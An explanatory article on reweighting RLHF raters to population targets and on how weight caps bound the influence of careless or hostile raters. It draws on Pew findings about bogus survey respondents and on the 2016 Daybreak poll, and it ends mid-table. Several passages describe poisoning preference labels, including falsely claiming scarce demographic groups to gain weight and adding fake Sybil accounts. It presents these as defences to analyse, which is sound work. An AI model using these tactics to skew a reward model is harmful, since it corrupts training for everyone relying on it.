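# Weight Caps as a Limit on How Far a Few Bad Raters Can Move a Reweighted Reward Model

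## How reweighting gives a few raters extra influence

Companies that build language models pay people, called raters, to compare the models' answers, and then train the models towards the answers the raters preferred. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters rarely resemble the public that will use the model, and some groups hardly appear among them. Opinion pollsters have long corrected unrepresentative samples by giving each member of an under-represented group more weight, so that the group's share of the total weight matches its share of the population. Model developers can do the same with raters, but this also gives more weight to any careless or hostile rater in such a group. The obvious protection is a weight cap, an upper limit on how much weight one rater can have. How much it protects depends on what the bad raters do and on how training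 uses their labels.

### Preference labels and the reward model

To make a preference label, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. Nobody can collect labels for every response a model might produce, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a prompt and a single response and outputs one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that raters would like better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, a language model with one extra linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into the reward. Developers use the reward to pick the best of several candidate responses or as the training signal in reinforcement learning.

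A label records only which of two responses won. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, relates these labels to numerical rewards by treating the chance of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ as the logistic function of the difference in their rewards.

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded labels are as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of one loss term per label, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

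$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A label adds about 0.05 to the total loss if the model already scores the preferred response 3 higher than the other, and about 3.05 if it scores the preferred response 3 lower. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for reward modelling on pairwise data.

Unweighted training counts every label once. Weighted training multiplies each label's loss by a non-negative weight before summing, so a label with weight 5 adds as much to the total as five copies of it would. One use for these weights is quality control. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use a small trusted dataset to learn which labels help and which hurt. Their weights cut a reward model's loss on held-out science, maths and coding comparisons by 15% compared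 with unweighted training. Demographic weights, by contrast, depend on who gave a label, regardless of its quality.

### Reweighting to population targets

Early rater pools were small and unrepresentative. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compare several in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. None of the 28 raters who supplied most of the feedback for a study by Bai and colleagues was 55 or older, and none of the 19 raters of Ouyang and colleagues who answered a demographic survey was 65 or older. PRISM is much broader. Its 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries, answered a survey, and most then talked with some of 21 language models and scored the responses. Even so, 64.6% are white, only 106 (7.1%) are 65 or older, 14 are Middle Eastern or Arab, and 8 are Indigenous.

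The skew matters because different groups prefer different responses. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models for the HUMAINE project. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of these shifts reflect only small differences in preference, since many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. Still, a pool of mostly young raters would have ranked the Mistral model higher than the public as a whole did.

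Why a developer should care about this depends on the raters' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes the possible roles. If raters merely extend the designers' own judgement, worries about representation are misplaced. If they have some authority of their own over how the system behaves, representation is fairly directly a matter of fairness. The paper also raises the possibility that a minority group should have some influence even when its numbers are too small to earn it proportionally.

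The correction takes one division. Sort the raters into strata, groups that share attributes such as age or ethnicity. A rater's weight is then the stratum's target share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

$$w = \frac{\text{target share}}{\text{sample share}}$$

Weights of this form average 1 over the whole pool. If the target for people aged 65 and over were 20%, each of PRISM's 106 raters in that group would have a weight of 0.20 / 0.071, or about 2.8, and would count as much as 2.8 average raters.

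Developers can avoid large weights by recruiting more evenly across groups. Petrova and colleagues filled 22 demographic groups to similar size, with at least 1,848 comparisons in each, so no group's estimate depended on only a few people. They adjusted for population only after fitting the model, by estimating how far each group departs from the average and then combining those departures in census proportions. This approach costs money, and it isn't available when somebody else has already collected the data.

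### The Soft Panel objective

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) proposes the Soft Panel, a reweighted objective for existing data, as part of a framework called Democratic Preference Optimization. The idea comes from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw members by lot (sortition) under quotas that make the panel resemble the population. Sana and colleagues set quotas on seven attributes for a panel of 145, with US adults as the target population. An algorithm called LEXIMIN then builds a lottery over panels that satisfy the quotas, making the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This gives each rater $i$ an inclusion probability $\pi_i$, which tends to be high for raters with scarce attributes because a valid panel needs people like them and there are few to choose from.

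A companion scheme, the Hard Panel, draws one panel and trains on its members' labels alone. The Soft Panel keeps everybody and multiplies each rater's mean loss by a rater weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left[ \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j \in D_i} \ell_j(\theta) \right], \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the model being trained, $D_i$ the set of rater $i$'s labels, and $N_i$ the number of those labels, so the term in square brackets is rater $i$'s mean loss. When $w_i = \pi_i$, the objective equals the Hard Panel objective averaged over the whole lottery. This is because rater $i$ is on the panel with probability $\pi_i$ and makes up 1/145 of it when selected, and the inclusion probabilities sum to 145, so $Z = 145$.

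Dividing by $N_i$ means that a rater who submits 200 comparisons has no more influence than one who submits 20, so raters' influence differs only through $w_i$. When weights are scaled to average 1, a rater's weight is $\pi_i$ times 1,394/145, where 1,394 is the number of raters in the data. A person whom the lottery picks half the time therefore has weight 4.8, and no sortition weight can exceed about 9.6 because no probability exceeds 1. For the loss $\ell$, Sana and colleagues use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and applies a logistic loss of the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model's own probabilities. The Bradley–Terry loss can also be used for $\ell$.

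They trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on PRISM, which yields 57,750 preference pairs from those 1,394 raters. GPT-5.2 then ranked the results against a 75-clause constitution drawn from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 broadly representative US adults. At the largest size, the Soft Panel model beat the model with unweighted training in 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval 50.6 to 53.4), while the Hard Panel model, trained on a tenth of the pairs, beat it in 61.8% and ranked first overall. The Soft Panel's small advantage may not come entirely from representativeness, because the unweighted baseline also lacks the division by $N_i$. Sana and colleagues describe cleaning steps that remove placeholder text and participants without comparisons, but none that screen for careless or hostile raters.

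### Three bad raters in a thousand

Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters belong to a stratum S with a target share of 10%. Each rater in S has weight 0.10 / 0.02 = 5.0, and each of the other 980 has weight 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.918, so one rater in S counts as much as 5.4 raters outside it. Suppose also that three of the 20 raters in S are bad raters.

| | Raters | Weight of each | Share of heads | Weight share |
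| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad raters in S | 3 | 5.0 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Honest raters in S | 17 | 5.0 | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| All other raters | 980 | 0.918 | 98.0% | 90.0% |

Here, a group's weight share is the sum of its raters' weights divided by the sum of all raters' weights. The three bad raters make up 0.3% of the raters but hold 1.5% of the weight. If they had been in the large stratum, they would have held just under 0.3% of the weight.

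A shorter way to the same number starts from the contamination rate, the fraction of raters in a stratum who are bad. In S it is 3/20, or 15%, and

$$\text{weight share of the bad raters} = \text{target share} \times \text{contamination rate} = 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.015$$

This formula does not depend on the size of the whole pool. If the developer hires another 1,000 raters, none of them in S, the three bad raters drop to 0.15% of the pool. But S is now only 1% of the pool, so each of its members has weight 10, and the three still hold 1.5% of the weight. Only adding honest raters to S would dilute their influence. If S supplied its full 100 raters out of 1,000, everyone would have weight 1, and the three would hold 0.3% of the weight, the same as their share of the raters.

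### What a bad rater controls

A bad rater controls the labels on the comparisons they make. In open-ended collections such as PRISM and HUMAINE, raters also write the prompts. They may also control the demographic attributes that their weight depends on. PRISM participants described their ethnicity in their own words, which produced 264 distinct answers. The researchers sorted these into groups by hand, with help from the recruitment platform's screening data where it existed. A rater who can guess which groups are scarce can gain weight by claiming to belong to one. HUMAINE participants could complete the task once for each demographic group they qualified for, at full pay each time, so even someone with no interest in the models had a reason to claim extra groups. A bad rater cannot change the formula for the weights, the training code or other people's labels.

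Careless labels are those that raters give without paying attention. Petrova and colleagues had a language model watch for one-word messages and similar signs of low effort, and removed participants after three warnings (under 1.6% of the sample). Such a check would miss raters who answer without having a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters do this, as survey respondents do. They found that inconsistency among raters leans in particular directions rather than averaging out as noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency does not prove carelessness, though, since a person with a weak but real preference can also waver.

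Poisoned labels are chosen to move the result. A rater who clicks at random on a pair with a clear winner is wrong about half the time, whereas a poisoner can mislabel every comparison that matters and label the rest honestly. Several poisoners can also agree to push in the same direction. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has flagged real bot and adversarial entries among its votes, and Driss and colleagues used 10,000 of them in their experiments. Kirk and colleagues raise a case that falls between random clicking and poisoning. PRISM participants had to continue the conversation with the model they scored highest, so some may have favoured an offensive model because it was more fun to talk to. They would have been paying attention and not trying to influence the trained model, but their labels would still have misrepresented what people want from it.

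The adversarial leverage of a set of bad raters is the largest change they can cause in the result. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat representation and limits on manipulation as parts of the same design problem. They require their method to satisfy two axioms, population-proportional alignment and population-bounded manipulability.

Bad raters can get into the data in two ways, which give them different shares of the weight. An attacker may corrupt raters who are already enrolled, for instance by paying them. The head counts then stay fixed, and three corrupted members of S hold 1.5% of the weight, as in the table. Or the attacker may add new raters, possibly fake accounts that one party controls (a Sybil attack). If three newcomers join the 20 honest members of S, the stratum grows to 23, each member's weight falls to about 4.4, and the newcomers hold 0.10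 × 3/23, or 1.3%, of the total weight. This is slightly less than three corrupted members hold, but the attacker can add more newcomers, and each one takes weight only from the honest members of S.

### What a weight cap is

A per-rater cap lowers every weight above a limit $c$ to $c$, so that $w' = \min(w, c)$, with $c$ stated as a multiple of the average weight. With $c = 3$, each rater in S would count 3 instead of 5, and the developer would have to decide whether to leave the stratum short of its 10% or make up the difference another way. A per-stratum cap limits the total weight share of one stratum, however many raters it contains. Sana and colleagues mention clipped weights as an option for the Soft Panel, but for a statistical reason, which is to limit the variance of training when a few raters have much of the weight.

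## Careless and false respondents in small groups: what surveys have found

The 15% contamination rate in the example of stratum S was an assumption. Survey researchers have measured how many respondents answer carelessly or falsely in online polls. Their figures are useful here because people in these polls, like paid labellers, sign themselves up and work quickly for a small reward. Bad answers in the polls are far more common among respondents who claim to be young or Hispanic, two groups that researchers are keen to recruit.

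### Impossible answers

In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Opt-in surveys recruit through advertisements, email lists and reward schemes rather than by drawing people at random. The share of Americans who hold such a licence rounds to 0%. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to have one, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic and 2% of non-Hispanic respondents. The real rates of careless or false answers were probably higher, because these figures leave out careless respondents who happened to click "no".

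Pew attributes this to people claiming sought-after identities to get past screening questions and collect the reward, though it adds that the precise reasons are hard to pin down. Another possibility is that surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question, and some respondents click "yes" to everything. Either way, the 24% figure comes from people who ticked the box for Hispanic, so it is weak evidence about actual Hispanic Americans.

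If the stratum's target share is 12%, these respondents would get 2.9% of the total weight at a contamination rate of 24%, compared with 0.24% at a rate of 2%. Their false claims also make the stratum larger in the sample, so its members may have ordinary weights that a per-rater cap would not reduce.

Careless and false respondents can greatly distort results. An opt-in poll in December 2023 found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". In January 2024, Pew asked the same question of 5,140 members of its own panel, which it recruits from randomly chosen addresses, and found that 3% of under-30s agreed. If honest young people answered alike in the two polls, at least 18% of the under-30s in the opt-in poll must have been "bogus", as Pew calls them, and more if any of the bogus respondents disagreed with the statement. The same calculation for opposition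 to legal abortion, which was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's, gives at least 32%. These figures are rough because opt-in and random samples can also differ in other ways.

Estimates for whole samples are lower. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports Pew's 2020 estimate as 4 to 7% of opt-in respondents. In a 2023 Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. The rate was 15% among those under 30 and 19% among those claiming to be Hispanic, but 1 to 2% in randomly recruited panels. A developer who checked only the overall rate would underestimate the problem in the groups where it is worst.

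### Three screening methods

The natural response is to remove bad respondents before computing weights. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of doing this for Pew, using an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults from 14 to 19 November 2024. Everyone could finish the survey. Mercer then identified the respondents each method would have removed and computed new weights for the rest.

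Trap questions were the easiest way to detect careless or false respondents. Some let respondents claim that they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, or received payments from a railroad agency that closed in 1920. Later questions asked whether they had visited the International Space Station or served on a Polar-class icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% of the sample fell for each trap, and 18% fell for at least one.

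The second method was Sentry, a commercial prescreening system. It asks a few short questions designed to expose inattention and habitual "yes" answers, checks that written answers fit the question, and looks for technical signs of fraud such as duplicate internet addresses. In this sample, 48% of respondents failed at least one check.

The third method was to ask respondents for their name and home address and look for them in a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give these details, and 73% of those were found in the database, so 36% of the sample was matched.

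Researchers cannot directly identify bogus respondents, so Mercer compared three symptoms. The first was answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions. The second was giving a written answer that was gibberish, irrelevant or probably machine-written. The third was the order effect, which is how much more often people choose an answer when it appears first in the list. This effect should be close to zero for attentive respondents.

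| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents left | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| – aged 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| – Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average order effect, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
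| – aged 18 to 29 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| – Hispanic | 12 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

Some of the improvement follows directly from how the methods select respondents. A trap question removes people who answer "yes" to it, which includes those who say "yes" to everything, and the prescreening includes its own written question. The order effect is a fairer test because neither method selects on it directly. Both methods cut it roughly in half, which is useful but still leaves a lot of careless answering.

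Matching respondents to voter files made things worse because it removed the wrong people. It discarded everyone who declined to give their name and address, and these respondents were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them answered "yes" ten or more times, compared with 12% of those who agreed. It also kept many bogus respondents whose details matched a real voter, though perhaps not themselves. The rate in the matched sample was still about 12%, so the database lookup does not seem to have reduced the share of bogus respondents by this measure.

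Screening raters out of a stratum also raises the weights of those who remain. Trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, so screening with them shrinks the Hispanic stratum more and raises its members' weights more. In the running example, dismissing the three bad raters from S would raise the weight of each of the other 17 from 5.0 to 5.9. This is worthwhile if the screen is accurate, but if it mostly removes honest people, any bad raters it misses gain weight.

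Careless answers also favoured one candidate. Before screening, the survey had Trump and Harris tied at 48% each in the 2024 election, 2 points short of Trump's actual share and correct for Harris's. Every screening method moved the estimate further from the result, giving Harris a lead of 3 points with trap questions, 6 with prescreening and 7 with voter-file matching. The survey appears to have had too many Harris supporters among its valid respondents, which bogus votes for Trump had hidden. Respondents with problematic written answers favoured Trump by 29 points, even though the survey randomised the order of the two candidates. They probably weren't Republicans in particular, because when an earlier Pew study asked about the 2020 election, respondents who said "yes" to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks many such respondents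 pick whoever won.

Mercer trimmed every set of weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so the unscreened column of the table already shows the error that remains under a mild cap. Such trimming lowers only the largest 1% of weights, so it can do little about large numbers of bad respondents with ordinary weights.

### One panelist with 30 times the average weight

A poll during the 2016 presidential campaign had the opposite problem, because one respondent had a very large weight. The Daybreak poll, run by the University of Southern California (USC) with the Los Angeles Times, asked a panel of about 3,000 people each week how likely they were to vote for each candidate. It published a rolling seven-day average, which usually showed Trump ahead when other polls showed Clinton ahead. The New York Times' *How One 19-Year-Old Illinois Man Is Distorting National Polling Averages* traced part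 of the difference to one young Black Trump supporter, who could improve Trump's margin by 1 point on his own. Miller (2016), in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*, reports that his weight was as much as 30 times the average respondent's and 300 times the smallest. When he skipped a week and dropped out of the seven-day window, Clinton took the lead for the first time in a month.

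A simple calculation gives about the same 1-point figure. A weight of 30 among 3,000 respondents is 1% of the total weight, so if the other respondents were evenly split, one man certain to vote for Trump would move the margin by 1 point. He had more influence within his own group. The poll's target for Black Americans was 12.8% of the total weight, so he held nearly 8% of that group's weight, which helps explain how he could lift Trump into double digits among Black voters by himself.

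USC computed the weights by raking, which scales them to match one population distribution after another and repeats until all of them fit. The scaling factors multiply, so a person in three underrepresented categories, each needing a factor of about 3, ends up with a weight near 27. *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (Meijer, 2016) states "We do not trim weights" and explains that this reduces bias, though it increases standard errors, and makes the program faster and more stable, which mattered because the calculation had to run unattended every night.

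USC had capped weights on the same panel only months earlier. *2015 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice Weighting Procedure* (Angrisani, 2016) describes how weights for a survey of consumer payments were kept between a quarter of the average and 4 times the average. The procedure spread the trimmed weight evenly over the untrimmed respondents, raked again, and repeated this up to 50 times. With the same ceiling, the young man would have held about 0.13% of the Daybreak poll's weight and moved the margin by about an eighth of a point.

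The Los Angeles Times disputed how much he mattered in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*. It put his effect at "often less than a point" and noted that another heavily weighted young Black man on the panel strongly supported Clinton. It also recalculated the poll without the adjustment for how people said they had voted in 2012, which generally moved the result by one to two points, more than the young man did. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, wrote that excluding the young man would change the popular-vote estimate by less than 1%, in comments reproduced by Gelman (2016) in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*. These accounts are compatible with the 1-point claim, since a 1-point change in the margin is about half a point on each candidate's share.

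The newspaper's side has the better evidence about what caused the poll's error. The final poll had Trump winning the popular vote by 3 points, and he lost it by 2. In Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, the survey director, Jill Darling, blames a surplus of rural panelists and says that correcting for it would have put Clinton ahead by close to 2 points. Ernie Tedeschi, an economist, reweighted the data and brought it into line with other polls without trimming the weights. So a cap would have made the poll steadier from week to week but left most of its error.

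The young man seems to have been what he said he was, a Black Trump supporter. Nothing suggests otherwise, and USC recruited its panel from randomly selected addresses, which makes it hard for anyone to join on purpose. His weight magnified an unusual honest view just as it would have magnified a false one. A cap applies to honest and false answers alike, and it would have cut the Clinton supporter's influence as well. Gelman argued that USC shouldn't have been choosing between trimming and not trimming in the first place. He recommends multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates each small group's opinion partly from other groups' answers, then combines the groups in population proportions. The HUMAINE researchers' adjustment is close to this.

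### What carries over to preference labels

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the workforce behind preference labels, often crowdworkers and contractors, whose output depends on training, qualification filters, pay and task design. These conditions vary so much between labelling projects that Pew's contamination rates cannot substitute for measuring a particular project. The 18% of respondents caught by Pew's trap questions also cannot be compared with HUMAINE's removal rate of under 1.6%, because Pew counted anyone who gave a single impossible answer, while HUMAINE removed people only after repeated warnings.

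HUMAINE's pay rules created an incentive to claim extra identities that not every project has. PRISM's free-text question about ethnicity ruled out errors from clicking "yes" by habit. Each rater also makes many judgements, which gives a developer more chances to catch inconsistency than a ten-minute survey does.

Random clicking probably does less harm to preference labels than to polls about rare beliefs. Suppose honest raters prefer one response to another by 60 to 40, and 18% of raters click at random. The recorded split becomes roughly 58 to 42, and the popular response still wins. If that 18% all chose the less popular response instead, the popular one would fall to 49% and lose. The direction of careless labels therefore matters more than their number, and the 2024 voting answers are a warning here. Randomising which response appears first keeps raters who always pick the first one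 from favouring either response, but it would not correct for a shared shortcut such as always choosing the longer response.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stress could produce a shared bias of this kind, because people who label distressing material under the same conditions may drift in the same direction. Ordinary quality control would miss it because it looks for raters who disagree with the rest. This is still a hypothesis, as they propose tests and an audit but report no measured rates. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking.

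The share of automated raters is harder to estimate. Arena's flagged votes show that bots do reach preference data, but not at what rate. In Mercer's survey, a language model probably wrote about 1% of the written answers, counting only those in an easily recognised style. Pew's researchers now consider opt-in surveys increasingly vulnerable to AI-driven fraud, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Mercer could inspect written answers, but when a rater asks a language model which response is better and then clicks on it, the click is the only record.

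## How a weight cap limits the shift in an average

After demographic weighting, the share of raters who prefer one response to another is a weighted average. A weight cap gives an exact guarantee on how far a few bad raters can shift such an average, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### The weight-share bound

Let $y_i$ be rater $i$'s label, a number between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for preferring response A and 0 for preferring response B), and let $w_i$ be the rater's weight. If the bad raters have weight share $a$, the weighted mean splits into two parts:

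$$\bar y = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i} = a\,\bar y_{\text{bad}} + (1-a)\,\bar y_{\text{honest}}$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{bad}}$ and $\bar y_{\text{honest}}$ are the weighted means among the bad raters and among everyone else. The bad raters control only $\bar y_{\text{bad}}$, which must lie between 0 and 1. Moving it from one end of that range to the other shifts $\bar y$ by $a$, so their adversarial leverage over the average equals their weight share. In the running example, the three bad raters in S hold 1.5% of the weight, so they can lower support for A by at most 1.5 percentage points, from 50% to 48.5%, and only if all three would honestly have chosen A.

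A's lead over B moves twice as far, because every point that A loses goes to B. The average shifts less when compared with the result without the bad raters. That shift is $a$ times the gap between their mean and the honest mean, or half of $a$ when honest raters are evenly split. The Daybreak poll's young Trump supporter moved the margin by about 1 point by taking part, and would have moved it by 2 if he had switched sides.

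How far the bad raters can shift an average depends on their share of the weight in that average. In an average over stratum S alone, the three bad raters hold 15% of the weight. A cap doesn't change that share, because it lowers all 20 weights equally.

For the pool as a whole, a per-rater cap puts a ceiling on $a$. If no weight exceeds $c$ times the average, $k$ bad raters have at most $kc$ average weights between them, out of a total of $n$:

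$$a \le \frac{kc}{n}$$

With a cap of 3, three bad raters among 1,000 hold at most 0.9% of the weight, whichever strata they belong to. Without a cap, a single rater could hold 10% by being the only member of a stratum with a 10% target. With the cap, an attacker would need at least 34 raters to hold 10%.

The bound also shrinks as the pool grows. If the developer hires another 1,000 raters outside S, the three bad raters still hold 1.5% of the weight without a cap, but at most 0.45% with a cap of 3. With that cap, S as a whole gets only 3% of the weight, below its target of 10%.

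### Scores without limits

A weight cap limits the shift in the mean only if labels have a limited range. If raters could give any number, a rater with 0.3% of the weight could change a score from 0 to 1,000 and raise the mean by 3, or change it to 1,000,000 and raise the mean by 3,000. Lowering the cap would not limit the shift, because the rater could compensate with a larger number.

To fix this, the developer can also limit the scores, raising any below $L$ to $L$ and lowering any above $U$ to $U$. The bad raters can then shift the mean by at most $a(U-L)$. Pairwise labels are already limited, since a rater can only choose one response or the other. Sana and colleagues convert PRISM's numerical scores into pairs and use only which score was higher, so a large gap between two scores has no more effect than a small one. The bound applies to weighted shares of labels, but it does not carry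 over directly to a reward model trained on them, because the Bradley–Terry loss for a single label has no upper limit.

### A cap of 3 in the running example

Lowering the weights of the 20 raters in S from 5 to 3 frees 40 of the 1,000 total units of weight. The developer can spread this weight over the other 980 raters, or multiply all 1,000 weights by the same factor so that they average 1 again.

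| | No cap | Cap of 3, released weight spread over the others | Cap of 3, all weights rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of each rater in S | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.125 |
| Weight of each other rater | 0.918 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Weight share of S | 10% | 6% | 6.25% |
| Weight share of the three bad raters | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.94% |

The weight cap cuts the influence of the three bad raters by two fifths, but it does the same to the 17 honest members of S, which biases the average against their stratum.

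Spreading the released weight also increases the weight of any bad raters outside S. The total weight share of bad raters falls from 3.3% to about 2.8% if 2% of the raters outside S are careless, but rises from 19.5% to 19.7% if 20% of them are. Because the cap moves weight out of S, it reduces the total influence of bad raters only when S has a higher contamination rate than the rest of the pool. This condition doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which raters to corrupt, because they would pick the raters with the largest weights. In this example, the cap reduces the most weight that one corrupted rater can hold from 0.5% to 0.3%.

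### How rescaling breaks the cap

The last column of the table breaks the cap. After the developer lowers the weights in S to 3, all the weights sum to 960 and average 0.96, so a weight of 3 is 3.125 times the average, with or without rescaling. The Soft Panel formula has the same problem because it divides by the sum of the weights. Clipping the weights in that formula and changing nothing else also leaves capped raters at 3.125 times the average. The excess grows with the amount of weight that the cap removes. If a cap removed half of the total, every capped rater would end up at twice the intended limit.

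Giving the released weight only to uncapped raters solves this problem but can push some of them over the limit. Suppose the pool also contains a stratum T, with 50 raters at a weight of 2.9. The 40 units released by S go to the other 980 raters in proportion to their weights, which raises each weight by 4.4%, and the raters in T end up at 3.03. The developer therefore has to repeat the step:

1. Scale the weights so that they average 1.
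2. Lower every weight above $c$ to $c$, and keep those raters at $c$ from then on.
3. Multiply the weights of all uncapped raters by a common factor that brings the average back to 1.
4. If any weight now exceeds $c$, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the example with T, a second round is enough. It leaves S and T at 3 and the other 930 raters at about 0.85. The procedure always ends, because each extra round caps at least one more rater, though it needs enough raters with nonzero weight to hold the full total under the cap. The final weights have a simple form:

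$$w_i' = \min(c, \lambda w_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is the one number that makes the final weights average 1. A developer can also find $\lambda$ without repeated rounds. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, a 2023 paper, gives an algorithm that sorts the largest weights, works out how many of them must sit at the cap, and rescales the rest in proportion. The result is the set of weights closest to the original ones, as measured by relative entropy, among all those that respect the cap.

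Survey statisticians have used repeated capping for years. *Extreme Survey Weight Adjustment as a Component of Sample Balancing (a.k.a. Raking)* (Izrael, Battaglia and Frankel, 2009) describes a program that trims and rescales weights for up to 50 cycles. In an example with 21,507 respondents, the program lowered 127 weights in the first cycle, 41 in the second, 2 in the third and none in the fourth, so a single pass would have left 41 respondents above their limits.

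By default, the trimming function in the R survey package trims weights only once and spreads the removed weight over the untrimmed observations, which can push some of them above the cap. In its documentation's example, a cap of 45 produces a largest weight of 45.74. The `strict` option repeats the trimming and brings the largest weight down to exactly 45. Pew Research Center's *trim_weights* (2020), which is built on this function, also trims once by default. An excess of 1.6% hardly matters for a survey's margin of error, but a developer who wants to promise that no rater exceeds the cap needs to turn on `strict`.

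Sana and colleagues train in small batches and divide by the total weight within each batch of comparisons, so the denominator changes from one batch to the next. A comparison with a very large weight raises the denominator of its own batch, which reduces its effect, while comparisons with small weights gain a little influence. A rater's average influence over training can therefore differ somewhat from the rater's share of the weight in the full dataset, so $kc/n$ becomes an approximate limit.

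### When the cap and the targets conflict

Under a cap of $c$, a stratum can reach its target share only if its share of the raters is at least the target divided by $c$. The 20 raters in S can hold at most 20 × 3 / 1,000, or 6%, of the total weight, so S cannot reach its 10% target. It would need at least 34 members.

When members of a stratum have different weights, the weight cut from those above the cap can go to those below it. Izrael and colleagues restore each demographic category to its own total, so weight taken from one member goes to others in the same category. They warn that raking with caps may never meet every target, and their program stops if the remaining gap levels off or fluctuates.

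The order of the steps determines whether the cap or the targets hold exactly. Pew Research Center (2026) adjusts its panel's weights to population benchmarks and then trims them, so the final weights can drift slightly from the benchmarks. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) trims first for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a nationwide test of school students. NCES's *Weighting Procedures for the 2022 Assessment* lists raking as the last step, and raking can lift a trimmed weight back over the threshold. NCES limits this effect by merging demographic categories whenever an adjustment factor would exceed 2, but a smaller factor can still push a weight over the cap. A developer worried about bad raters should apply the cap last or check it again after every later adjustment.

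### Capping comparisons, raters or strata

A cap on each comparison does little to restrain a rater who submits many of them. The Soft Panel data contain about 41 pairs per rater. If every comparison counted separately, a rater with 410 would have ten times the average influence, and 30 times if each comparison also had a weight of 3. A rater could produce more pairs by avoiding ties and continuing the conversation, because Sana and colleagues make a pair from any two responses in the same turn that received different scores. Four responses yield six pairs if all the scores differ and none if they are all equal.

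Researchers in differential privacy face the same problem because they add random noise to published statistics to hide each user's contribution, and the noise needed depends on how far one user could move the result. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, show that for samples of limited size, this distance is proportional to the number of records the user supplied. They prove that the optimal method, within a broad class, narrows the range of values allowed to users with many records. With labels of 0 and 1 and a threshold equivalent to 41 records, the method would change every 0 from a user with 410 records to 0.45 and every 1 to 0.55. Together, the 410 records could then move the mean no further than 41 ordinary records could.

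The Soft Panel sets the same kind of limit by dividing each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they made. A per-rater cap needs this division because the weight would otherwise apply in full to every comparison. However, the division also makes each comparison count for more when a rater submits very few. If a rater with a weight of 3 makes only one comparison, it counts as much as about 124 average comparisons. The overall bound still holds, but all of that rater's influence falls on one prompt.

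A per-rater cap applies to each account, so one person can get around it by using many fake accounts, but they can't get around a per-stratum cap this way. The table shows the largest share of weight that each cap would allow by itself in two cases. In the first, one rater in a pool of 1,000 makes ten times the average number of comparisons. In the second, 200 fake accounts join S, bringing the pool to 1,200, and each makes an average number of comparisons.

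| Type of cap | One prolific rater | 200 fake accounts in S |
| --- | --- | --- |
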